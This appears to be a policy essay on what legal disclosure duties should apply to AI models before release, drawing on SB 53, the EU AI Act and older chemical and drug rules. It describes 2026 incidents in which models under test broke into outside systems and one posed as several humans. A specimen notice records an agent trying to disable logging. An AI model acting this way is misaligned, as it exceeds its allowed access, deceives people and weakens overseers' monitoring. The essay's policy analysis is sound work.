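
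The example also weakens the case for a simple duty to test, because a law can require a company to test its model but can't guarantee that it tests for the right problems. Anthropic had tested the model extensively but missed a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. No statute could have listed that scenario. Anthropic is also cautious about how far its simulated results carry over to the real world.

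The harm in all these incidents came from safety testing, so a law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities, with the filters off, creates more occasions for models to reach outsiders. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". A duty to test therefore needs to come with a duty to contain and monitor the tests. In the United States, even the testing is optional, and it stayed so when the White House completed its framework for cyber tests a few weeks after the incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

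The sceptic can also reply that preparing a warning is worthwhile only if somebody will eventually read it, so the duty makes sense only for models on their way to release. That seems correct for customer manuals and age checks. But Internal Model 1 was never on its way to release, so a duty to prepare for its future users would not have applied to it. The case for duties covering such a model has to rest on the people it can affect now.

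### Which duties carry over

Some duties commonly described as owed to users exist only to inform customers, while others protect anyone the product might hurt.

| Duty | Before release | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice that a person is dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Carries over in part | Building the notice into the system |
| California chatbot notice (SB 243) | Lapses | Nothing, until the chatbot has a user in California |
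| Hazard warnings | Carry over in part | Warnings to staff and testers; notice to people already affected |
| Instructions | Carry over in part | Rules for staff and testers on permissions and containment |
| Age protections | Lapse | Only the work of building and testing them |
| Safe design | Carries over | The whole duty, extended to the test environment |
| Duty of care | Carries over | The whole duty |

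Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design and develop AI systems meant for direct interaction with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. This rule, which covers chatbots, has applied since 2 August 2026. The notice must reach people by their first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Before release, nobody needs the notice, because an engineer testing a model in-house already knows what it is. Providers must still prepare for it before release, because the rule covers how systems are "designed and developed".

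The duties in California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, do not apply before there are users. The law covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Its duties fall on whoever makes such a chatbot available to a user in the state. The main duty is to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for internal research or its own operations.

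The person who most needed to know they were dealing with an AI in 2026 was the maintainer of that open-source project, where one agent posed as several people. Article 50 would probably not have helped, even if the test had taken place in the EU, because nobody intended the system to talk to the maintainer. A design rule requiring developers to train agents not to pose as humans would have been more useful.

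A warning tells people that a danger exists, and an instruction tells them how to avoid it. Before release, both have a small, known audience that can act on them. An instruction for testers could be as simple as "state which systems are in scope". None of Anthropic's four test prompts did this, and the company thinks that doing so would probably have kept its models off the internet. The duty to warn and instruct customers does not yet apply, because the product may still change or never exist.

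SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours by default. It also requires measures against sexually explicit images. Frontier labs don't employ children, so these duties protect no one before release. Developers have to build the features before release and would be wise to test them, but having to comply at release already gives them a reason to do both.

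Courts usually judge a product's design as it was when sold, even though the design work happened earlier. For unreleased models, a duty of safe design has to cover the test environment as well as the model. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, but it had deliberately turned such filters off to measure the models' full ability. Protection during such tests therefore has to come from network limits, live monitoring, and someone with authority to stop the run.

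The duty of care has never depended on a sale. Under ordinary negligence law, it applies to a company's activities, including running an AI agent that nobody can buy yet. After July 2026, developers can't easily claim that a break-in by a model under test was unforeseeable. But negligence law is a limited remedy. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss between strangers, which many computer intrusions cause, and victims who never notice an intrusion won't sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft bill by a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

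#### The Senate draft

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a duty of care for frontier models. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. A follow-up story, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products.

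This duty would protect more people than the one in Senator Blackburn's bill, which covers only harm to users. The power to demand proof would also, in effect, require companies to prepare, since they can't produce evidence of reasonable steps they never recorded.

It is doubtful that the draft would cover a model like Internal Model 1, which is arguably not a product and has no release to block. Much would depend on the wording, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, pointed out that the negotiators had not published any. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" either. The incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside the duty anyway, because a stolen database falls far short of the nuclear and biological weapons that one Senate aide gave as examples.

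The talks then stalled. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, as saying that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

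### Three older regimes

Products in other industries can also hurt people before anyone buys them. Under American law, the duty to disclose starts at different points for defective products, experimental drugs and new chemicals.

#### Product liability

Product liability law comes closest to the sceptic's view. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, requires a product to have reasonable instructions and warnings when it is sold or distributed. Under this rule, a manufacturer that has distributed nothing has no duty to warn. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, similarly exempts a manufacturer from liability if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

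Product liability law casts doubt on two of the sceptic's premises. The commentary to the *Restatement* treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a manufacturer must start learning about its product before the sale to meet its duty to warn. And in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that swerved into oncoming traffic, the Supreme Court of California held that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the car and pick a reputable maker and bystanders can't. This reasoning contradicts the sceptic's premise that people's inability to choose is a reason to owe them no duty.

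A duty triggered by sale works well for cars but is a poor guide for AI, because an unsold car normally sits in a warehouse, while an unreleased model may already be at work inside a company. Such a model is more like a prototype that the manufacturer takes onto a public road. If the prototype hits somebody, ordinary negligence law and traffic law apply without any sale, and the victim knows what happened. People harmed by an unreleased model may never find out who harmed them, so the law that covers the period before sale does much less for AI than for cars.

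#### Drug trials

Kwon and Casper contrast AI law with drug regulation, where companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans and results before and during testing. The main filing comes before the first test on humans, when the company submits its laboratory and animal data, the manufacturing details and the trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. An ethics board also reviews the plan, and participants must normally be told the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and agree to take part. During the trial, the company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction, or 7 days if it is fatal or life-threatening. These duties apply years before approval, and most drugs that enter trials never reach the market.

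Human exposure triggers the filing, so a product can require disclosure before it has customers. A company may study a compound in test tubes and animals without making the filing. But a new drug shipped to a laboratory for such work must still carry a label that restricts it to research and warns against use in humans, even though no patients are involved yet.

Under Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act, a company that tests certain high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, in real-world conditions before marketing them must get informed consent from the people it tests them on. Those articles do not cover an ordinary safety test of a general-purpose model.

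The comparison with drug trials fails on consent. A trial has a list of participants, and the drug stays in their bodies. Hugging Face was not on any such list, and a developer can't ask the whole internet for permission. A compound also keeps the same structure between trial phases, so earlier data remain relevant, whereas a developer may retrain its model every week. The duty to report unexpected harm within days transfers best, because it requires neither consent nor a stable product, only that the company monitor for harm.

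#### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the duty to disclose starts even earlier. A company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical for a commercial purpose. The notice describes the chemical's identity, expected volume, uses, by-products and likely worker exposure, and includes any test data the company already has. The company generally does not have to run new tests. Since 2016, the EPA has had to decide what risk the chemical poses before manufacture can begin.

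The EPA's rules define manufacture for commercial purposes to include manufacture for the company's own use, so no sale is necessary. If AI law used this definition, it would in principle cover a model that only wrote code for its developer, and the long argument in Europe over what counts as placing a model on the market would matter much less.

The research exemption considerably narrows the notice requirement. A company may skip the notice if it makes only small quantities of the chemical, meaning no more than the research reasonably needs, and uses them solely for research and development under a technically qualified person. Research towards a commercial product qualifies. But the company must still tell its own researchers, and anyone to whom it directly supplies the chemical for research, about any health risk it has reason to suspect. This condition bears directly on the sceptical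 argument, because Congress and the EPA required companies to inform these people even when they excused them from informing the government.

This exception doesn't apply to laboratories that follow prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity, which don't have to evaluate the risks first. Good containment can substitute for knowledge of the danger, which is sensible if the containment works. OpenAI and Anthropic mistakenly believed that their test environments were sealed.

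The exemption's "small quantities" condition would work poorly for AI. The amount of a chemical limits how many people it can reach, and an inspector can weigh it. A model has no comparable quantity. A company can run thousands of agents from one set of weights, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face started from a research test. The condition "solely for research and development" would be even looser, because it covers using a model to build its successor, the internal use that worries people most. If the exemption were copied word for word, developers would not have to notify anyone outside the company about that use, though they would still have to warn their staff and testers.

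## Who could receive a disclosure before release and what it would contain

The possible recipients of a disclosure before release are the public, a regulator bound to secrecy, outside evaluators, the developer's own staff, and investors. AI law could require developers to disclose some facts to one group but not to another. US chemicals rules already do this. They excuse a company from notifying the EPA about small quantities of a chemical used for research, but still require it to warn its own researchers.

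### The public

Members of the public can't test an unreleased model or refuse to deal with it, but they can put pressure on the people who control it. Journalists can compare a developer's conduct with its promises, security teams can prepare for kinds of attack they did not yet expect, and voters can complain to their legislators. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that legislators and ordinary citizens alike have no real view of what unreleased models can do, or of whether developers keep their own safety commitments. Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute also signed the letter. The signatories asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

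People need to know that a developer is using a model stronger than any it sells, what broad kind of danger testers found, whether anyone outside the company has checked, and whether the model has affected outsiders. They don't need much technical detail. Test prompts and working attack methods would add little and would help attackers. Even a bare announcement carries some risk, because thieves learn whose weights are worth stealing and competitors learn what is possible.

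An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publicly disclose their risk assessments of internally used models. The version of 5 September 2025 instead required confidential summaries to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped the independent audits required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The list does not link particular changes to particular opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. The committee held its hearing six days after the amendments and cautioned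 that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

### A regulator in confidence

A regulator can use details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. It can compare one developer with another, ask follow-up questions, and warn the agencies that would have to respond to an attack. To do this, it needs to know what the model can do without its filters, what systems the model can reach, how much of the model's work people check, and what has already gone wrong. One way to organise this information is to ask whether the model, or a disloyal employee using it, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

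California's law requires much less. Under *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025), each large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The section sets no template or minimum length for the summary.

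Because the duty is to summarise "any" assessment, a developer that has assessed nothing in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. The developer must follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses risk from internal use. Skipping assessments might therefore breach the framework, depending on how firmly it commits the developer to regular ones. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A short, accurate summary would probably comply even if it were unhelpful.

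OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public-records law. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes that OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports on to others, but it mentions no such power for the internal-use summaries. OES's yearly report to the legislature, due from January 2027, covers incidents in aggregate but not these summaries. This omission is odd, because Ziosi and her coauthors describe the law as partly a way to generate evidence for future policy. California could fix this without exposing any company by adding an anonymised account of the summaries to the yearly report. The office is at least gaining some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

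New York will require similar confidential summaries from January 2027, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. The state's separate disclosure statement covers the company's owners and contacts, not the model. Illinois will also require a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file to "operate" a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every year. "Operate" is broader than "deploy" and may well cover a model that only employees use.

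#### What the European AI Office receives

The EU splits the information between two documents, a framework and a model report. The framework sets out the developer's general method, how the developer decides that a remaining risk is acceptable, and who inside the company is responsible. The model report applies this method to one model. It describes the model's architecture, abilities and intended operation, the risks the developer identified, the safeguards, and the role of independent evaluators. It must also justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, so the AI Office can check the reasoning as well as the result.

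The model report also covers how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is close to what a regulator would want to know about internal use, but a model that never goes on sale needs a report only if internal use counts as placing it on the market. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the public receives a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

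#### Reports on AI that helps build AI

None of these filings directly measures how much AI contributes to building the next model. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that would give the federal government more information about this. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had already set out a detailed scheme in August. The scheme would apply to developers that have begun training a model above 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and it counts internal use as deployment.

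The scheme copies the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file confidential figures on four categories of research work every quarter, and file again whenever the degree of automation changed materially. The main measure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category, because an examiner can audit it. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement it. Each filing would also state what fraction of the AI's outputs a human examined, whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge them, and whether reviewers could intervene before the outputs entered the company's other work.

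ARI justifies the special treatment by arguing that automated research could speed up every other danger, and that human oversight declines as automation grows. The filings could also help settle a dispute over whether AI that improves AI will produce runaway progress, as some people expect, or whether the process will stall, as others expect. The evidence is currently held by companies that have reasons not to share it.

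The audited measure may be harder to define than the blueprint suggests. Suppose an AI agent running on 10 chips designs an experiment that then runs on 1,000 chips for the same length of time. The share of autonomous work is about 1% (10 of 1,010 chips) if only the agent's chips count, and 100% if the experiment's chips count too. The blueprint leaves measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to settle this before figures from different companies could be compared.

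The government would publish aggregate findings, and companies would have to publish summaries only for the category of safety, evaluation and oversight. The public would presumably learn how much a developer relies on AI to check its models, but not to build them. The think tank IFP wants more openness, recommending that companies publicly share information on trends and risks in research automation and that Congress require transparency by law about how they manage those risks.

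Candid filings could also expose a developer to political interference. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. Under the blueprint, the government could not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and developers could correct honest errors without punishment. But a truthful filing could still lead to an examination or tighter reporting duties, so developers would still have some reason to write vaguely.

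### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need access to the model as well as documents so that they can test it themselves. The EU's Code of Practice mentions versions that refuse few requests, the model's written reasoning and internal activity, its instructions, its training data and earlier test results. Evaluators can then find dangers the company missed and tell a regulator which of the company's claims their tests support. But each additional evaluator could leak attack methods or the model itself, and AISI's tests in July showed that evaluators can lose control of a model too.

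Evaluators may also be unable to tell anyone what they found. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought control over what their evaluators publish, according to *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026). The two companies had been telling British lawmakers that voluntary pledges were not enough. Some control is reasonable because a report might contain a working attack, but that doesn't justify a veto over unwelcome conclusions. A law could let the developer remove attack details and trade secrets, as long as the evaluator could mark what was removed and send the full report to a regulator.

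In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR's independent estimate is much more valuable than the company's own, but readers can't examine most of the best evidence for it.

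### Staff and directors

The developer's employees can act faster than anyone else, by cutting a model's permissions or stopping a test, but they need different information. The engineers who contain a model need its records, including any that embarrass the developer, while someone in finance may need only a list of things the model must not do and a number to call. Giving every employee all the information would let more people leak or misuse it.

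SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who manage safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, with monthly updates on what the company has done. It protects these employees if they report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Legislators removed contractors from this protection in the same amendments that made the internal-use assessments confidential. According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's SB 5 requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk, which makes it hard for a board to claim later that it didn't know about them.

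California's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". One of the three, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. Whichever account is right, safety researchers shouldn't have to guess what they may tell an evaluator. The law could require developers to write those rules down in advance and give the evaluator a copy.

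### Investors

Investors can sell their shares, demand better management, or sue. They need to know about risks that could affect the company's value, such as a model it may be unable to release or an incident that could bring large claims. The effect on the company's value reflects only part of a catastrophic risk, because owners can lose no more than their investment, while victims may lose far more.

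Investor disclosure can nevertheless reveal facts about unreleased models. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document an American company files before offering shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. Either an observed or an expected speed-up meets that threshold. Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A prospective shareholder could read in a public document that Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research considerably, which is the sort of conclusion that SB 53 would let it send to California in confidence.

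This channel opened because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A developer that stays private does not have to make such a public filing, and securities law does not require even a listed company to reveal every important fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence violates the main federal rule against misleading investors only if it turns something the company said into a half-truth. The law is stricter for documents such as the S-1, where leaving out a required fact can itself create liability.

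Reports to regulators can strengthen investors' claims. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. According to Pao and colleagues, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while reporting rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. When investors sued, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and, in March 2025, allowed key claims to proceed. AI developers that file candid quarterly summaries will create a similar record. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure such language against a technical definition. This protects companies but makes their public statements less informative.

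### Secrecy, error and compelled speech

Developers object that reports would expose trade secrets valuable to competitors, such as a model's size, its training method and the share of research that AI performs. Confidential filing largely resolves this objection, but filings can leak, which is a reason to keep them short. When developers publish documents under SB 53, they may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. These rules do not cover the confidential summaries that developers write for OES. A developer can leave things out of a summary without saying so, and OES may therefore know less about what is missing than a reader of a redacted public report does. Requiring every confidential filing to list its omissions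 would help.

Before companies file disclosures, legislators should also decide which parts will be public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets in pesticide data as property and held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data after explicitly promising confidentiality. A regulator that promises to keep a whole document confidential therefore can't easily publish part of it later.

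The security objection is more serious, because a regulator that holds notices from every frontier developer is an attractive target. If California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels all hold copies, an attacker needs to break into only one of them. But officials can understand most risks without weights, attack code or the layout of the company's network, and when they do need such material, they can inspect it on the developer's premises. Illinois will let developers require on-site review and limit copying when auditors examine their records.

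Early results may also mislead. Testers may underestimate a model they have had for a week, and retraining may make an alarming result obsolete. This is a good argument against publishing raw scores but a weaker one against telling a regulator, because the people deciding whether to use the model internally are relying on the same results. The notice should state which version was tested, how long testers had it and what they did not try, and the developer should correct it when something important changes.

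**Compelled speech** is a specifically American problem. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a law that makes a business state purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells generally survives if it reasonably relates to a legitimate government interest and is not unduly burdensome. A law that makes a company express an opinion usually has to meet a much stricter standard.

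xAI has challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI's appeal was pending in June.

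The ruling supports a duty to report at release more than a duty to report before release, because an unreleased model has no consumers to assess it. To defend the earlier duty, the state would have to rely on another interest, such as protecting people the model could harm. That interest is at least as weighty, but courts developed the lenient test in advertising cases and might not apply it here.

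Keeping disclosures confidential does not avoid the compelled-speech problem either. Another California law required online businesses to write reports, which the state would have kept confidential, on how their services might harm children. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California still treated the reports as compelled speech and kept the requirement on hold, largely because businesses had to give opinions on a contested subject. A duty to judge whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable looks similar. A duty to state how many of a model's code changes a human reviewed is much easier to defend. SB 53's weak wording may be an advantage here, since the law requires developers only to summarize assessments they have already made, not to give a new opinion on a question the state has chosen.

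### A specimen notice

The notice below is for an imaginary model, Heron, from an imaginary developer, Larkspur. It goes well beyond what SB 53 requires. Most lines state facts that an examiner could check, and the developer's opinion is on a separate line.

| Line | Confidential entry | Could it be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkspur; safety officer and 24-hour telephone number | Yes, except the number |
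| Model and status | Heron, version of 12 January; in internal use since 15 January; no release planned | In part: "We use an unreleased frontier model internally" |
| Training computation | 4 × 10^26 operations | In part: "Above 10^26" |
| Internal use | 900 employees use it for coding; 300 agents run research experiments | In part: the kinds of work, without the numbers |
| Access | Can change research code and start jobs on up to 2,000 chips; cannot reach its own weights or the internet | No |
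| Research automation | Agents started jobs that used 38% of research computing power this quarter, up from 21% | No |
| Human review | Staff reviewed 6% of the model's 40,000 code changes before use | In part: the percentage |
| Dangerous abilities | Completed 7 of 10 simulated network attacks with filters off; biology tests unfinished | In part: "Reached our cyber threshold; biology not yet known" |
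| Limits of the tests | Testers had eight days; Larkspur has retrained the model since | Yes |
| Incidents | On 19 January an agent tried to switch off a logging tool; a monitor stopped it; no outside system affected | In part: a short account once Larkspur has fixed the weakness |
| Safeguards | Live monitoring of all agents; two named engineers can stop every run | In part: without the names or the monitor's design |
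| Outside evaluation | One evaluator, with access to the unfiltered model; Larkspur may remove only attack details and trade secrets from its report | Yes |
| Developer's judgement | Catastrophic risk from internal use is low; the monitor may miss deliberate concealment | Only if Larkspur chooses |
| Omissions | Training method and the monitor's design, as trade secrets and for security | Yes |

Larkspur would probably object most to publishing the human-review line. A figure of 6% means that 37,600 code changes went into use without a person reading them first, and newspapers would report that. But the percentage would be of almost no help to anyone trying to build or attack the model, and employees, investors and people affected by the technology could press the company to improve it. Whether to publish the automation figure is harder to decide. It might matter more to the public than any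 other number on the page, but competitors could also learn from it how much of their own research they could automate. It stays confidential here, with the expectation that the regulator would publish a combined figure for all developers.

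## What event should start a duty during development

A law that required a notice like Larkspur's would also have to specify when the notice is due. Release can't be the trigger if the developer may never release the model. Existing and proposed rules suggest seven other triggers.

| Trigger | How well it tracks risk | Can an outsider observe it? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
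| Planned training run | Poorly, since the model does not exist yet | Partly, through chip purchases and data centres | Plan just below the threshold, then continue |
| Training computation | Roughly | Partly, if somebody else runs the data centre | Get the same abilities from less computation |
| Test result showing a dangerous ability | Best of the seven | Only with access to the model | Test late, weakly or not at all |
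| "Extensive" internal use | Well, if permissions count as well as volume | No | Interpret the word narrowly |
| Material change to the model | Well, if small changes add up | No | Split a large change into small ones |
| Total computation spent running the model | Moderately | Partly | Move the work to a smaller model |
| Fixed calendar | Not at all | Yes, because a missing filing is obvious | Make changes just after a filing |

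*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, judges a threshold by how early a developer can know the figure it uses, how easily anyone can measure that figure, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 includes close versions of these tests. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must apply them in its annual recommendations on whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The tests tend to conflict with the aim of tracking risk. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, but size is a weak guide to what the model will do. The most informative evidence comes later, and mostly only the developer has it.

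### Plans and training computation

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have started duties before training. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the Attorney General. SB 53 dropped these procedures, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

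It was reasonable for a training run to trigger the duty to write a protocol, because a developer can write one without knowing what its model will be able to do. A duty to describe the model's abilities at the same point would have produced guesses. A trigger can also come too late. A developer can hardly apply rules to its training data if it learns only after deployment that the rules cover it.

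The federal government tried a lighter approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models, and the department proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after filing a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this, so that officials could distinguish it from a company that had failed to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

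The weakness of this trigger is the word "planned". Nobody outside a company can observe its intentions, and the company itself may not know six months ahead how large a run will be. The EU's two-week notice for models above 10^25 operations avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on a calculation that an official can repeat, using the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

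The Commerce Department's rule would also have required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, which could complete a 10^26-operation run in under 12 days at full speed. A cluster of that size is much harder to hide than a plan to train a model. SB 1047 would have required a cluster's operator to assess whether a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so. This works for a developer that rents its computers, but not for one that owns its data centres, as Google does.

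Training computation is a popular trigger because developers can estimate it early and measure it in fairly standard ways, but it is a weak guide to danger. LawAI, a legal think tank, lists developments that could make such thresholds obsolete, including more efficient training methods, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), and the growing use of extra computation when a model runs. *The California Report* concludes that training computation works best as an easily applied first filter for choosing which developers and models to examine more closely.

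EU officials may also designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations based on its size, test results or reach (for example, if it has 10,000 registered business users). A panel of scientists can alert them to models that don't meet the numerical criteria. Reach doesn't help identify models before release, when they have no registered users.

Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods made it possible to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the department would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. LawAI argues that quick and regular updating should be central to the design because every threshold will go out of date. The Act would only partly meet that aim, since the department's updates could only narrow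 the law's coverage.

### Test results

A test result tracks risk better than the other triggers because it measures the abilities people worry about. It also doesn't depend on the developer's plans for the model. A trigger that included failed alignment tests would have required OpenAI to notify a regulator about GPT-6.1 Astra even though the company shelved it.

Developers usually run the tests themselves, so if only a bad result creates a duty, they have a reason to test late or gently. They could also train the model to pass, as Kwon and Casper warn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a similar lesson from an earlier AI rule in New York, which shows that most companies can fail to comply when they decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. An outsider with access to the model can at least repeat a test, which is often easier than reconstructing how much computation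 went into training.

A law could remove much of the incentive to avoid testing by requiring the tests within, say, 30 days of the end of the main training run and treating an untested model as if it had failed. This would not help if the tests missed the danger, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5.

### Internal use

SB 53 singles out models that a developer uses "extensively internally" but doesn't define the phrase. Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to the length or volume of use, how closely the company integrates the model with other systems, or how much it relies on the output. These measures can conflict. Suppose 800 employees use a model to tidy up their emails, while three agents running on the same model can start training runs and change the company's security software. The agents are more dangerous, even though the email use is more extensive. Even when a use is clearly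 extensive, the developer only has to review its risk assessments as its own framework describes, and doesn't have to tell anyone that the use has begun.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally at all. California's SB 1047 had an even more specific trigger, the first use of a model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or to legal compliance. Before that use, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or similarly grave harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Within 30 days after that use, the developer would have had to give the Attorney General a signed statement describing the possible harms and the risk that its precautions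 were not enough.

The exception covered only training and evaluation of the model itself. A model that wrote code for a separate successor would therefore have been in use, even if the company called the work research. It would have been harder to classify a model that produced training data for its own next version. The threshold was also very low, since one engineer asking the model to draft an email would have met it. But a rule that applies slightly too early is better than one whose starting point nobody can identify, and a firm that has spent $100 million on training a model can reasonably be expected to assess it before anyone relies on it for work.

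Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could instead limit how much total computation a developer may use to run a model before duties begin. For example, the limit might be 10^23 operations. If a model needs about 400 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), 1,000 agents each producing 50 tokens a second around the clock would reach that limit in about 58 days. Twenty agents would take nearly eight years. The trigger would separate a small trial from a large automated workforce. It would also limit how much a company could use a model under weaker security before the legal precautions applied.

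But 20 agents that can copy the model's weights may be more dangerous than 1,000 that sort invoices. A company could also distil the model into a smaller one that does the same work with less computation, which might restart the count from zero. Developers now have models practise tasks many times during training, so the rule would have to say whether practice counts as running the model. Kwon and Casper consider mechanical limits like this one verifiable. That is plausible if a cloud company meters the use, but an electricity meter on a developer's own data centre can't show which model is running.

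### Calendars and continuous change

The main advantage of a fixed schedule, such as the quarterly summaries in California's SB 53, is that developers don't have to judge whether something important has happened. The FRONTIER Act would keep the quarterly cycle but require the Commerce Department's agreement before a developer could change it, whereas SB 53 does not require a developer to get agreement.

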